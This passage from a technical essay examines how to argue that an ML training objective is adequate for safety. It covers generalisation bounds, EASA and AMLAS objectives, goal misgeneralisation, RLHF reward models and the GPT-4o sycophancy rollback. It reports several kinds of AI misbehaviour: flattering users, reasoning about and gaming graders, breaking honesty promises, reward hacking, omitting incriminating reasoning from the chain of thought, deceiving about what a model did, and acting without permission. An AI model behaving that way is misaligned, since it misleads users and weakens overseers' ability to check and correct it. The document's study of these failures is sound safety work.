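Here $f$ is the trained model, $m$ is the error metric, $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the training data $D_{\text{train}}$, and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error in operation. Under a bound, the gap between $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ is smaller than some $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$, taken over the training sets of the same size as $D_{\text{train}}$ that the developers might have drawn.

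EASA's example of a bound uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels. With VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the bound is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

If $d$ and $n$ are both one million and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.83. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in the training images might miss up to 84% on the road, so the bound is useless. Reducing the bound to 0.05 with the same family of models would take about 3.5 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that neural networks often need an unreasonable amount of data to make such bounds small enough. It suggests that applicants obtain bounds from a large test set in the meantime.

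Test data give much tighter bounds because they played no part in choosing the model. Training selects the model that happens to fit the training images, so the VC bound has to hold for every model in the family at once, whereas a test bound has to hold for only one. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence the true error rate exceeds the rate on $n$ independent test cases by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

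For 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. A detector that misses 5% of 10,000 test pedestrians therefore has a true miss rate of at most about 6.2%, which is within a 7% limit. If 100 of those pedestrians are running children, the margin for them alone is about 12 percentage points.

If a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A system with a failure rate of $p$ passes all 3,000 with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

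In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor argues that when commercial aviation engineers need high confidence that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per hour, the limited operation before certification adds almost nothing to what they could already claim. The contributor accepts that the calculation assumes constant conditions, which is normally wrong, but still finds it useful because a claim is overoptimistic if the evidence is too weak to support it even under ideal conditions.

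These calculations also assume independent test cases. If the 10,000 cases are 50 frames of each of 200 people, and the detector either finds a person in every frame or never does, the sample size is effectively 200 and the margin is almost nine percentage points. Choosing between models on the test data can also make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true miss rate of 7.5%, and the developers test each on 1,000 pedestrians. If chance affected each result independently, the best candidate would typically have a measured miss rate of about 5.9%, so it would appear to meet the limit. EASA warns that developers who change the data or training after a disappointing test may need a new test set.

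### What a tight bound leaves open

Each of these bounds holds only for the chosen error metric and for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test set, so a fault in the metric or the test set can make the bound misleading. A test on 10,000 patients could have shown very precisely how well the American care-management program predicted medical costs without revealing that cost was a poor measure of illness.

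The sampling distribution matters just as much. Suppose the test images that gave the 6.2% bound contain no fog, and 2% of the pedestrians the car meets are in fog. If the detector misses all of those, its overall miss rate could be as high as 8.1%. Testing on more images without fog would tighten the 6.2% bound but would give no information about the miss rate in fog.

EASA's VC bound has a related weakness when developers enrich their training data. It assumes that the training set comes from the distribution the system will encounter in use. If running children are ten times as common in the training set as on the road, the bound doesn't directly relate training error to error in traffic.

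The remaining verification objectives concern specific conditions as well as averages:

- LM-10: The applicant tests the trained model against its requirements and confirms that the test cases cover all of them.
- LM-11: The applicant analyses how stable training is, for example when some training examples change, labels contain errors or the random initialisation differs.
- LM-12: The applicant verifies that the trained model remains stable throughout the ODD under disturbances such as sensor noise, including at edge and corner cases.
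- LM-13: The applicant tests the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on out-of-distribution inputs, and on "adversarial" cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect its behaviour.
- LM-14: The applicant uses the test set to verify the bounds from LM-04.

LM-13 could reveal an omission in the requirements, because some of its test cases do not depend on them. LM-14 is easy to satisfy if the bound is loose. Almost any detector would have a test error within 83 percentage points of its training error, so an assessor should check how tight the bound is as well as whether it held.

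The adequacy claim is about what training tends to produce, and only LM-11 addresses that directly. Tests of a single trained model can satisfy all the other objectives.

### Equal scores, different models

In their experiments on underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues showed how much testing a single model can miss. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the public image collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from the same pre-trained starting point. They then stress-tested the copies on heavily corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

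| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would have had no assurance that it was accurate on blurred or pixelated images.

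Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and the drop varied by only a few points either way between copies trained with different seeds. This shared drop suggests that ordinary training does too little to prepare the model for pixelated images. An engineer could discover that by testing one copy, but would need several to measure the variation between seeds.

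This variation can affect a safety threshold. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had similar calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one. A threshold that balances misses against false alarms on the familiar cameras could therefore be wrong on the new one, by an amount that depends on the seed.

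Each full training run counts as one trial of the claim that the objective is adequate. If a developer trains ten detectors and all ten pass demanding stress tests, the share of runs that produce a bad detector could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, or about ten days on one server at four hours a run. This is practical for a small network but perhaps not for a large one. A developer who can do only a few runs can learn much more about the resulting detectors than about the objective.

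### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Underspecification can also affect what a trained agent appears to aim for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward, so the reward function expressed the intended goal exactly. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

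Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A test on 10,000 held-out levels with the coin at the end would not have distinguished the two objectives, and would have given a reassuring bound on the failure rate.

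The reward function was correct, but the objective also includes the training levels, which could not distinguish the two goals. Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels made goal misgeneralisation much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in later tests.

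A model can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't match the right one perfectly in training. In another game, agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. It isn't obvious that this was a mistake, because nobody had specified whether the colour or the shape mattered when turning the intent into a requirement.

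A braking controller could learn to brake for the stripes of a marked crossing instead of for people if every pedestrian in its simulator is on one, because both behaviors earn the same reward. Developers could check for this by simulating a marked crossing with nobody on it and a person somewhere else.

*CoinRun* (2023) proposes a different remedy, an agent that keeps learning on the new levels without information about their reward. Developers could perhaps use this before release, but EASA does not currently accept aviation systems that keep learning in service.

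These experiments used older image classifiers and simple games, so their figures are poor guides to how often a current system would fail. The logical problem applies to any type of network, because a set of tests cannot distinguish two behaviours that agree on every case in it. A newer example is the simulated delivery vehicle of 2025, which stayed within its limit on average time in unsafe zones in random tests but exceeded it in tests that began near the obstacle. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from 2021 to 2024, evaluated verification methods and concluded that assurance and certification still need significant advances. Its recommendations include more research on real-time monitoring.

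### Evidence that depends less on the training metric

Developers can avoid some of these problems by measuring something other than what they trained and tuned the model on, for example by building tests from hazards. In Stage 6 of AMLAS, engineers run the whole system through operational scenarios and compare the results with the original system safety requirements. For the crossing, one scenario might have a child run out from behind a parked van, and the engineers would record whether the car stopped in time. The result doesn't depend on the miss rate or on how annotators draw boxes, so it could reveal a fault in either.

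Scenario tests also cover only hazards that somebody identified, and a simulator may omit effects that matter, such as the reflections that confuse laser sensors. A failed test doesn't show whether the objective, the brakes or some other part was responsible. To use such a test as evidence about the objective, engineers would have to repeat it with detectors from several training runs and keep the rest of the car the same.

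An independent team can also choose its own metric, such as how hard the car would have to brake after each miss, which can distinguish between detectors with equal miss rates. The team should choose this metric before seeing any results and withhold it from the developers for the same reason it withholds the verification data. If both metrics improve when the loss falls, the evidence for the objective is much stronger than if only the developers' metric does.

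Interpretability checks examine what the model relies on. For a medical system that marks regions of a retinal scan before giving a diagnosis, Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the marked images without the diagnosis, to see whether the marked regions make sense. For the pedestrian detector, engineers could digitally remove the stripes from an image of a crossing and leave the person unchanged. If the detector's estimated probability of a pedestrian fell from 0.9 to 0.3, it would be relying on the stripes, even if it had found every pedestrian in the test set.

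The CoinRun experiments show that such checks can reveal a fault but, used alone, can mislead engineers about what the agent will do. Training used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that its estimates were highest near the end wall and that a visible coin made no discernible difference, which correctly suggested a fault. The high estimates seemed tied to the wall itself, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

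### Safety performance indicators

Developers can run all of these checks before release, when they still have to guess what the system will encounter. UL 4600 requires them to keep checking the safety case against field data, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. A 1% miss rate on one camera is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise the safety case.

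Some safety performance indicators are lagging, such as the number of collisions, and others are leading, such as the number of unexpected emergency stops. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, report that developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone under UL 4600. For perception, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the standard's public voting draft calls for at least the rates of missed objects and false alarms.

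Measuring misses in the field is awkward, because a car that misses someone doesn't know it. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) suggests comparing redundant sensors. If two of three sensors detect an object and the third does not, the car can count a probable miss by the third. Koopman (2021) breaks the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into smaller claims, one of which is that it detects them. An indicator for that claim could look like this:

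- Claim: In service, the camera detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Metric: Of the people whom both the radar and the laser scanner report within 50 metres, the share whom the camera detector misses. Each person counts once, in a randomly chosen frame.
- Threshold: 7.3% in any week in which the fleet records 20,000 such people.

The threshold is slightly above 7% to allow for chance. If the true rate were exactly 7%, the fleet would record about 1,400 misses in an average week and more than 1,460 in about one week in 20. A week with 1,500 misses would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false.

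The overall miss rate can hide a higher rate among children, so children need a separate indicator. If 200 of the 20,000 people are children and the limit for children is also 7%, developers would expect about 14 misses at that limit and could set the threshold at 20. Somebody would have to identify the children by another method, such as reviewing a sample of the recordings.

Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false even though its indicator shows no violation. The camera comparison could easily fail this way, because people who are hard for one sensor to detect may be hard for the others too. Suppose the camera actually misses 10% of pedestrians. If the radar and laser scanner together confirm 99% of the people the camera finds but only 60% of those it misses, the measured miss rate is 6.3%, which is below the threshold. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to catch such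 cases. One raises an alarm if a loss occurs when no lower-level indicator has shown a violation.

For rare events, the fleet's total number of incidents matters more than any single incident. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. If the fleet has driven 10 million kilometres, a single incident has a probability of about 10% even when the true rate is within budget, so it is weak evidence that the rate is too high. Two incidents would have a probability of about 0.5%, which is good reason to think the rate exceeds the budget.

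After a violation, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) recommend that developers find and fix the root cause, which may lie in the training data. The pattern of misses can help identify it. If misses are concentrated among people in wheelchairs, the labels or their weight in the loss may be at fault. If misses increase for everyone but only on a few cars, dirty lenses are more likely. Without this analysis, a violation shows that the detector fails its requirement but reveals little about the objective.

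Developers could also attach an indicator to the adequacy claim itself by comparing successive versions of the detector. Suppose a new version lowers the held-out loss from 0.20 to 0.18, but the field miss rate rises from 6.0% to 6.6%, with 20,000 people recorded for each version. The rise is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both versions are within the 7% limit, but the claim that a lower loss leads to fewer misses is in doubt. UL 4600 already requires developers to link SPI data to the version that produced them.

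The weather or traffic might have changed between the two versions. To rule that out, the developers could run the new version in shadow mode, where it processes the same images as the old one but does not control the car. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this kind of deployment for integration testing. Shadow mode would also let the developers discover a bad objective before anyone's safety depended on the new detector.

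## Objectives learned from human ratings and automated graders

The designers of the delivery vehicle could at least write a formula for distance and collisions, but nobody has one for how well a chatbot answers someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication. Developers of large language models therefore usually learn part of the reward from people's judgements or let another model assign it.

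### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a pipeline in which developers convert human preferences into a reward model, then train the language model to produce responses that people prefer. Typically, raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model $r$ is a network that gives each response a score. If the raters preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$, the loss on that pair is

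$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_w$. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If a share $q$ of raters prefer one of two responses, the average loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Developers therefore can't set a safety threshold on the raw score the way SMIRK's developers set one on the miss rate. The gap also measures how many raters agree, not how much harm is at stake. It is about 2.2 if nine raters in ten prefer one reply, whether because that reply is better written or because the alternative recommends a lethal dose.

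Developers then train the language model to score well, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best $\pi$ multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a flattering reply or a candid one, and 60% of raters prefer the flattering one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best model flatters about 98% of the time, even though the reward model predicts the raters perfectly and 40% of them preferred the candid reply.

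Developers can often grade mathematics and code with a program that checks the answer or runs tests. For work that is harder to check, they use language models as graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes these as models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. A test suite is more objective than a rater's taste, but a program can pass it by recognising the test cases and returning the expected outputs.

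### What happens to the five links

The crossing detector's requirements trace back to the hazard of the car hitting someone, but for a general chatbot, often no one has derived requirements from a system hazard. OpenAI's closest equivalent to such requirements is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A document like this can include a rule against flattering users, but that rule doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, and there may be no surrounding system with brakes or a second sensor from which to derive one.

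Anyone with the images and labels can recompute an image model's miss rate, but an automated grader's score depends on the data, labels and loss used to train the grader, so the grader needs its own adequacy argument. If another model labelled that training data, that model needs one too. The chain of arguments must end in judgements that people can check, such as expert ratings on a sample of conversations.

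Developers can train directly on the grader's score, which shortens the link from metric to loss and mostly removes the surrogate problem. But they also lose a useful cross-check. If they evaluate the model with the same grader they used to train it, any fault in the grader raises both the training score and the evaluation result. The American care-management program that used cost as its label had much the same problem.

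The data have to represent an open domain. Engineers can list distances and levels of rain for a road, but they have no comparable list for conversation, where the mix of topics also shifts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen even a year earlier. A reward that was adequate for homework questions could become inadequate as use changes, even if the model stays the same.

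### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback three days later.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several weighted reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. One ChatGPT update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and to the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

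This can happen even when no signal is wrong in itself. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.76 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch happens at about 36%, and a review of each signal by itself would miss it.

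OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the measures in those tests included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The model had been trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings, so its favorable A/B results were to be expected and were poor evidence that the new reward was good.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not evaluate sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called that the wrong decision. In terms of the five links, the requirement was written down, but nobody had turned it into a metric. One possible metric is the difference in praise when the same business plan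 is submitted once as the user's own and once as a stranger's.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative, giving spot checks more weight, and adding an optional "alpha" phase for early feedback. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine its core training techniques. The later list of process improvements deals almost entirely with catching a bad model and includes no separate review of the reward signals and their weights. How much the thumbs signal contributed is also still unclear. The natural check would have been to retrain without that signal and keep everything else the same, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

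The commitment to block launches seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### When the model learns about its grader

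A sycophantic model may have learned only that agreeable answers score well, but a more capable model can learn that a grader exists and work out what it rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because such a model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

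Apollo Research and OpenAI change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and what company leaders prefer by fine-tuning two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then face a coding task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

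| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. These checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so the rates don't describe any released model. Three of the four rates were well below the same checkpoints' rates beforehand, so the documents may also have made honesty more salient in general. The growth in the gap is therefore more informative than any single rate. On coding style, where the stakes were trivial, sensitivity to graders also trended upwards during training, while sensitivity to other authorities changed comparatively little.

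In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels mostly stopped the agent from running to the wall. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the same fix would work here. A model that predicts the grader correctly will also do well on the new cases, so training would not favour a model that shares the developers' aim. Adding cases would help only where the grader's judgement differs from the developers' and the developers notice.

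Reward hacking can also spread beyond the task on which a model learned it. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's production training in late 2025. Højmark and colleagues summarise that study and a related one as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, because models came to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. In their own experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to reward-hack shifted by 86 points.

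One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Training then no longer rewards the model for disobeying instructions, although Højmark and colleagues note that the model may still generalise badly.

Training for good behaviour in one area may also improve behaviour in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* reports that mixing a small share of conversations about traits such as truthfulness into reinforcement learning improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks. It also reports that training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of reward hacking and deception. These are a developer's findings about its own method, but together with the evidence on reward hacking they are a problem for any argument that treats each requirement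 separately, as AMLAS does. For example, a loose grader for coding exercises could be a reason to doubt a claim about honesty in medical conversations.

### What safety cases for frontier training claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The initial guidelines cover only training, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

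Several guidelines concern the objective directly. Developers should have AI agents and people review training data, and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the training environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that agents should find and repair flawed training environments, and that someone from another team should look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent. The training team has to answer the dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. After a serious incident, investigators should use targeted ablations or resampling to find the cause in training.

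The dissent is probably the most useful of these for arguing adequacy, because the person asked to find defeaters has less reason to overlook them. The data reviews show only that developers looked for bad rewards and fixed those they found. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns reward, so if reviewers repair 99 of 100 exploitable environments, the model may still find the last one and learn from it thousands of times.

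For now, OpenAI's argument for continuing a run doesn't depend on the objective being adequate. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company writes that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and relies heavily on security and sandboxing instead. It expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access. An adequacy claim therefore matters little while the model is in the sandbox and considerably more after release.

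Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, classify claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, or normative. The training objective matters a great deal to a claim about what a capable model will tend to do, but hardly at all to a claim that a model is incapable of some harm, because such a model cannot cause that harm whatever its training rewarded. The claim that an objective is adequate would fit best as a causal argument, with ablations as evidence.

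Comparative arguments are tempting because, as Lee and colleagues observe, many AI systems have no stable ground truth, so developers can only argue that a system is no worse than some baseline. The GPT-4o update would have passed such a comparison because users seemed to like it.

### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders should not be given this reasoning during reinforcement learning. If the reward depended on it, a model could get a higher reward by leaving out incriminating reasoning while behaving just as badly. AMLAS similarly keeps verification data from developers, because evidence loses much of its value once training has optimised against it.

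A grader that sees only the final answer can't penalise cheating that is visible only in the chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from graders is also easy to get wrong. Redwood Research reports that graders had access to it in some training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed.

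Even a chain of thought that training has not directly optimized is incomplete evidence. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A safety case could use the chain of thought to find faults in the reward, but should give little weight to a chain of thought that reveals none.

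### Which parts of AMLAS and EASA's guidance carry over

Although AMLAS is mainly for traditional models and EASA's guidance is for aviation, some of the reasoning survives the move to a language model.

| Part of the argument | For a general language model |
|---|---|
| AMLAS scoping, with assumption A1.1 | Mostly lost, since there may be no allocated requirements to assume correct |
| Validity of the requirements (G2.3) | Carries over as a claim that the grader's instructions faithfully express the written rules |
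| Data accuracy and data logs | Carry over to raters, their instructions and the grader's training data |
| Data completeness, and EASA's hypercubes | Don't carry over, because nobody can list the dimensions of conversation |
| Link between loss and metrics (LM-02) | Carries over, and should cover every reward signal and its weight |
| Bounds on new data (LM-04) | Hold only for prompts drawn like the test prompts, and users change what they ask |
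| Stability of training (LM-11) | Carries over in principle, but repeating a frontier run is very expensive |
| Independent verification (Stage 5) | Carries over, and has to include a grader that played no part in training |

Building the model into a product with a narrow purpose restores much of what is lost. In Lee and colleagues' case study, a government system for evaluating tenders, engineers can name the people a mistake might harm, set requirements and list the kinds of document the system will read.

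The product's developers may not control the model, though. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update it without notice, which undermines a safety case written for a fixed version. If a company had assured a product on ChatGPT's GPT-4o in early April 2025, it would have relied on a model trained with a different reward for a few days later that month, until OpenAI rolled the update back. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

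### Whether such cases are premature

One reasonable view is that nobody should be writing safety cases for frontier models yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case relative to a given context of deployment. A general chatbot has no very definite context, and its developers often discover what it can do only after training. OpenAI itself acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult. Mowshowitz doubts that following OpenAI's whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because the list will omit some. A document with the name and layout of a safety case could also persuade executives or regulators to accept more risk than its evidence justifies.

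Mowshowitz himself replies that developers should do it anyway, because full implementation would be far ahead of current practice. The GPT-4o case supports him. If OpenAI had needed to write down a metric for each behaviour that the Model Spec discourages, the missing metric for sycophancy would have been hard to overlook, and noticing it would have required no advance in alignment research.

The objection is much stronger against using these documents to justify approval than against writing them. An incomplete argument can justify stopping a run, since one good defeater is enough. To justify continuing, the developers would need evidence for the remaining claims, and there is still little evidence that a frontier model's reward is adequate. OpenAI's reliance on sandboxing during training is consistent with this.

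## An argument pattern for the adequacy of an objective

A developer can now find some kind of evidence for each of the five links, but still has to combine it into one argument about the objective. The published patterns for learned components mostly cover the requirements, the data and the finished model.

### What earlier patterns claim

*Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) pointed out the need for such arguments. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) presented a detailed pattern. Its main claim is that the learned model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context.

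That claim relies on several things that could be faulty, and Picardi and colleagues mark each with an assurance claim point, a small black square on a GSN diagram that shows where confidence needs its own argument. For example, good test results mean little if the test images are unrepresentative. A claim point on the images links to a separate argument for trusting them, which keeps the main argument short enough to follow.

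The pattern has six claim points, covering the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. At each one, developers list the properties the item should have and show how their activities ensured them. For the model, these properties are good performance, robustness and interpretability. The performance argument includes claims about the training process, the settings that control learning, and whether the performance metrics suit the requirement. Picardi and colleagues therefore cover the link from requirement to metric, but include no claim that the loss serves the metric. A developer could describe the training process at length without explaining what it minimises.

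Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, also include model training among the things to argue about. One reason for the gap may be how researchers have divided the subject. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) sorts earlier research into work on the structure of the assurance case and work on how much particular metrics reveal about safety, and the relation between a loss and a metric fits neither category.

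SMIRK's developers believe that theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They produced all 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes. Their development log explains how they chose the network and the confidence threshold, but for the loss, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports only that they used binary cross-entropy, the default of the YOLOv5 detector. They do recognise a closely related problem, since one of their three main lessons is that the score used to select a model encodes essential trade-offs, so the project team has to agree on it.

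AMLAS-RL, the version for reinforcement learning, has no separate claim about the reward either.

### The assembled pattern

Nearly all the parts of the pattern below appear in these publications, but none of them contains the whole pattern. The structure follows AMLAS, the link between loss and metric comes from EASA's LM-02, and much of the evidence comes from research on losses, labels and stress tests. Nobody has tried the whole pattern on a real project.

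- Goal O: In at least {share} of training runs, optimising {objective} produces a model with {intended safe behaviour} throughout {ODD}.
  - Context: {ODD}, {system safety requirements}, {model class and training procedure}, {loss or reward, data, labels and weights}.
  - Strategy: Argue over the five links from intent to trained behaviour.
    - Goal O1, intent to requirement: The written requirements express {intended safe behaviour} throughout {ODD}.
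      - Evidence: hazard analysis, expert review, and simulation of the worst component that the requirements permit.
      - Assumption: The rest of the system works as the hazard analysis supposes.
      - Main defeater: The requirements leave out {person or situation}.
    - Goal O2, requirement to metric: A model that reaches {threshold} on {metric} meets the requirements.
      - Evidence: a calculation from acceptable harm to the threshold, and a comparison of the metric with simulated harm.
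      - Assumption: Errors cluster no more than {amount}.
      - Main defeater: A model can reach the threshold while failing {group}.
    - Goal O3, operation to data and labels: The training data give each situation a suitable weight, and the labels record what the requirements are about.
      - Evidence: counts for each situation in the training data, and checks of the labels against direct measurements.
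      - Assumption: The list of situations omits nothing important.
      - Main defeater: The training and test data share a systematic error.
    - Goal O4, metric to loss or reward: On these data, a model that scores better on {loss or reward} also scores better on {metric}.
      - Evidence: a proof or bound, an ablation, and a comparison of models from independent training runs.
      - Assumption: The relation holds among models good enough to release.
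      - Main defeater: The loss improves while {metric} gets worse for {group}.
    - Goal O5, loss to trained behaviour: In at least {share} of runs, training reaches a good value of {loss or reward}, and the model does about as well on {metric} elsewhere in {ODD} as on the data.
      - Evidence: stress tests and scenario tests on several independently trained models.
      - Assumption: The tests resemble operation.
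      - Main defeater: Models with equal scores behave differently in {condition}.

To fill in the blank for the share of runs, developers have to decide what "tends to produce" means. They need O3 and O4 to extend their measurements to situations they could not test. If another model supplies the reward, O4 also needs a filled-in pattern for that model.

### Where it attaches to AMLAS

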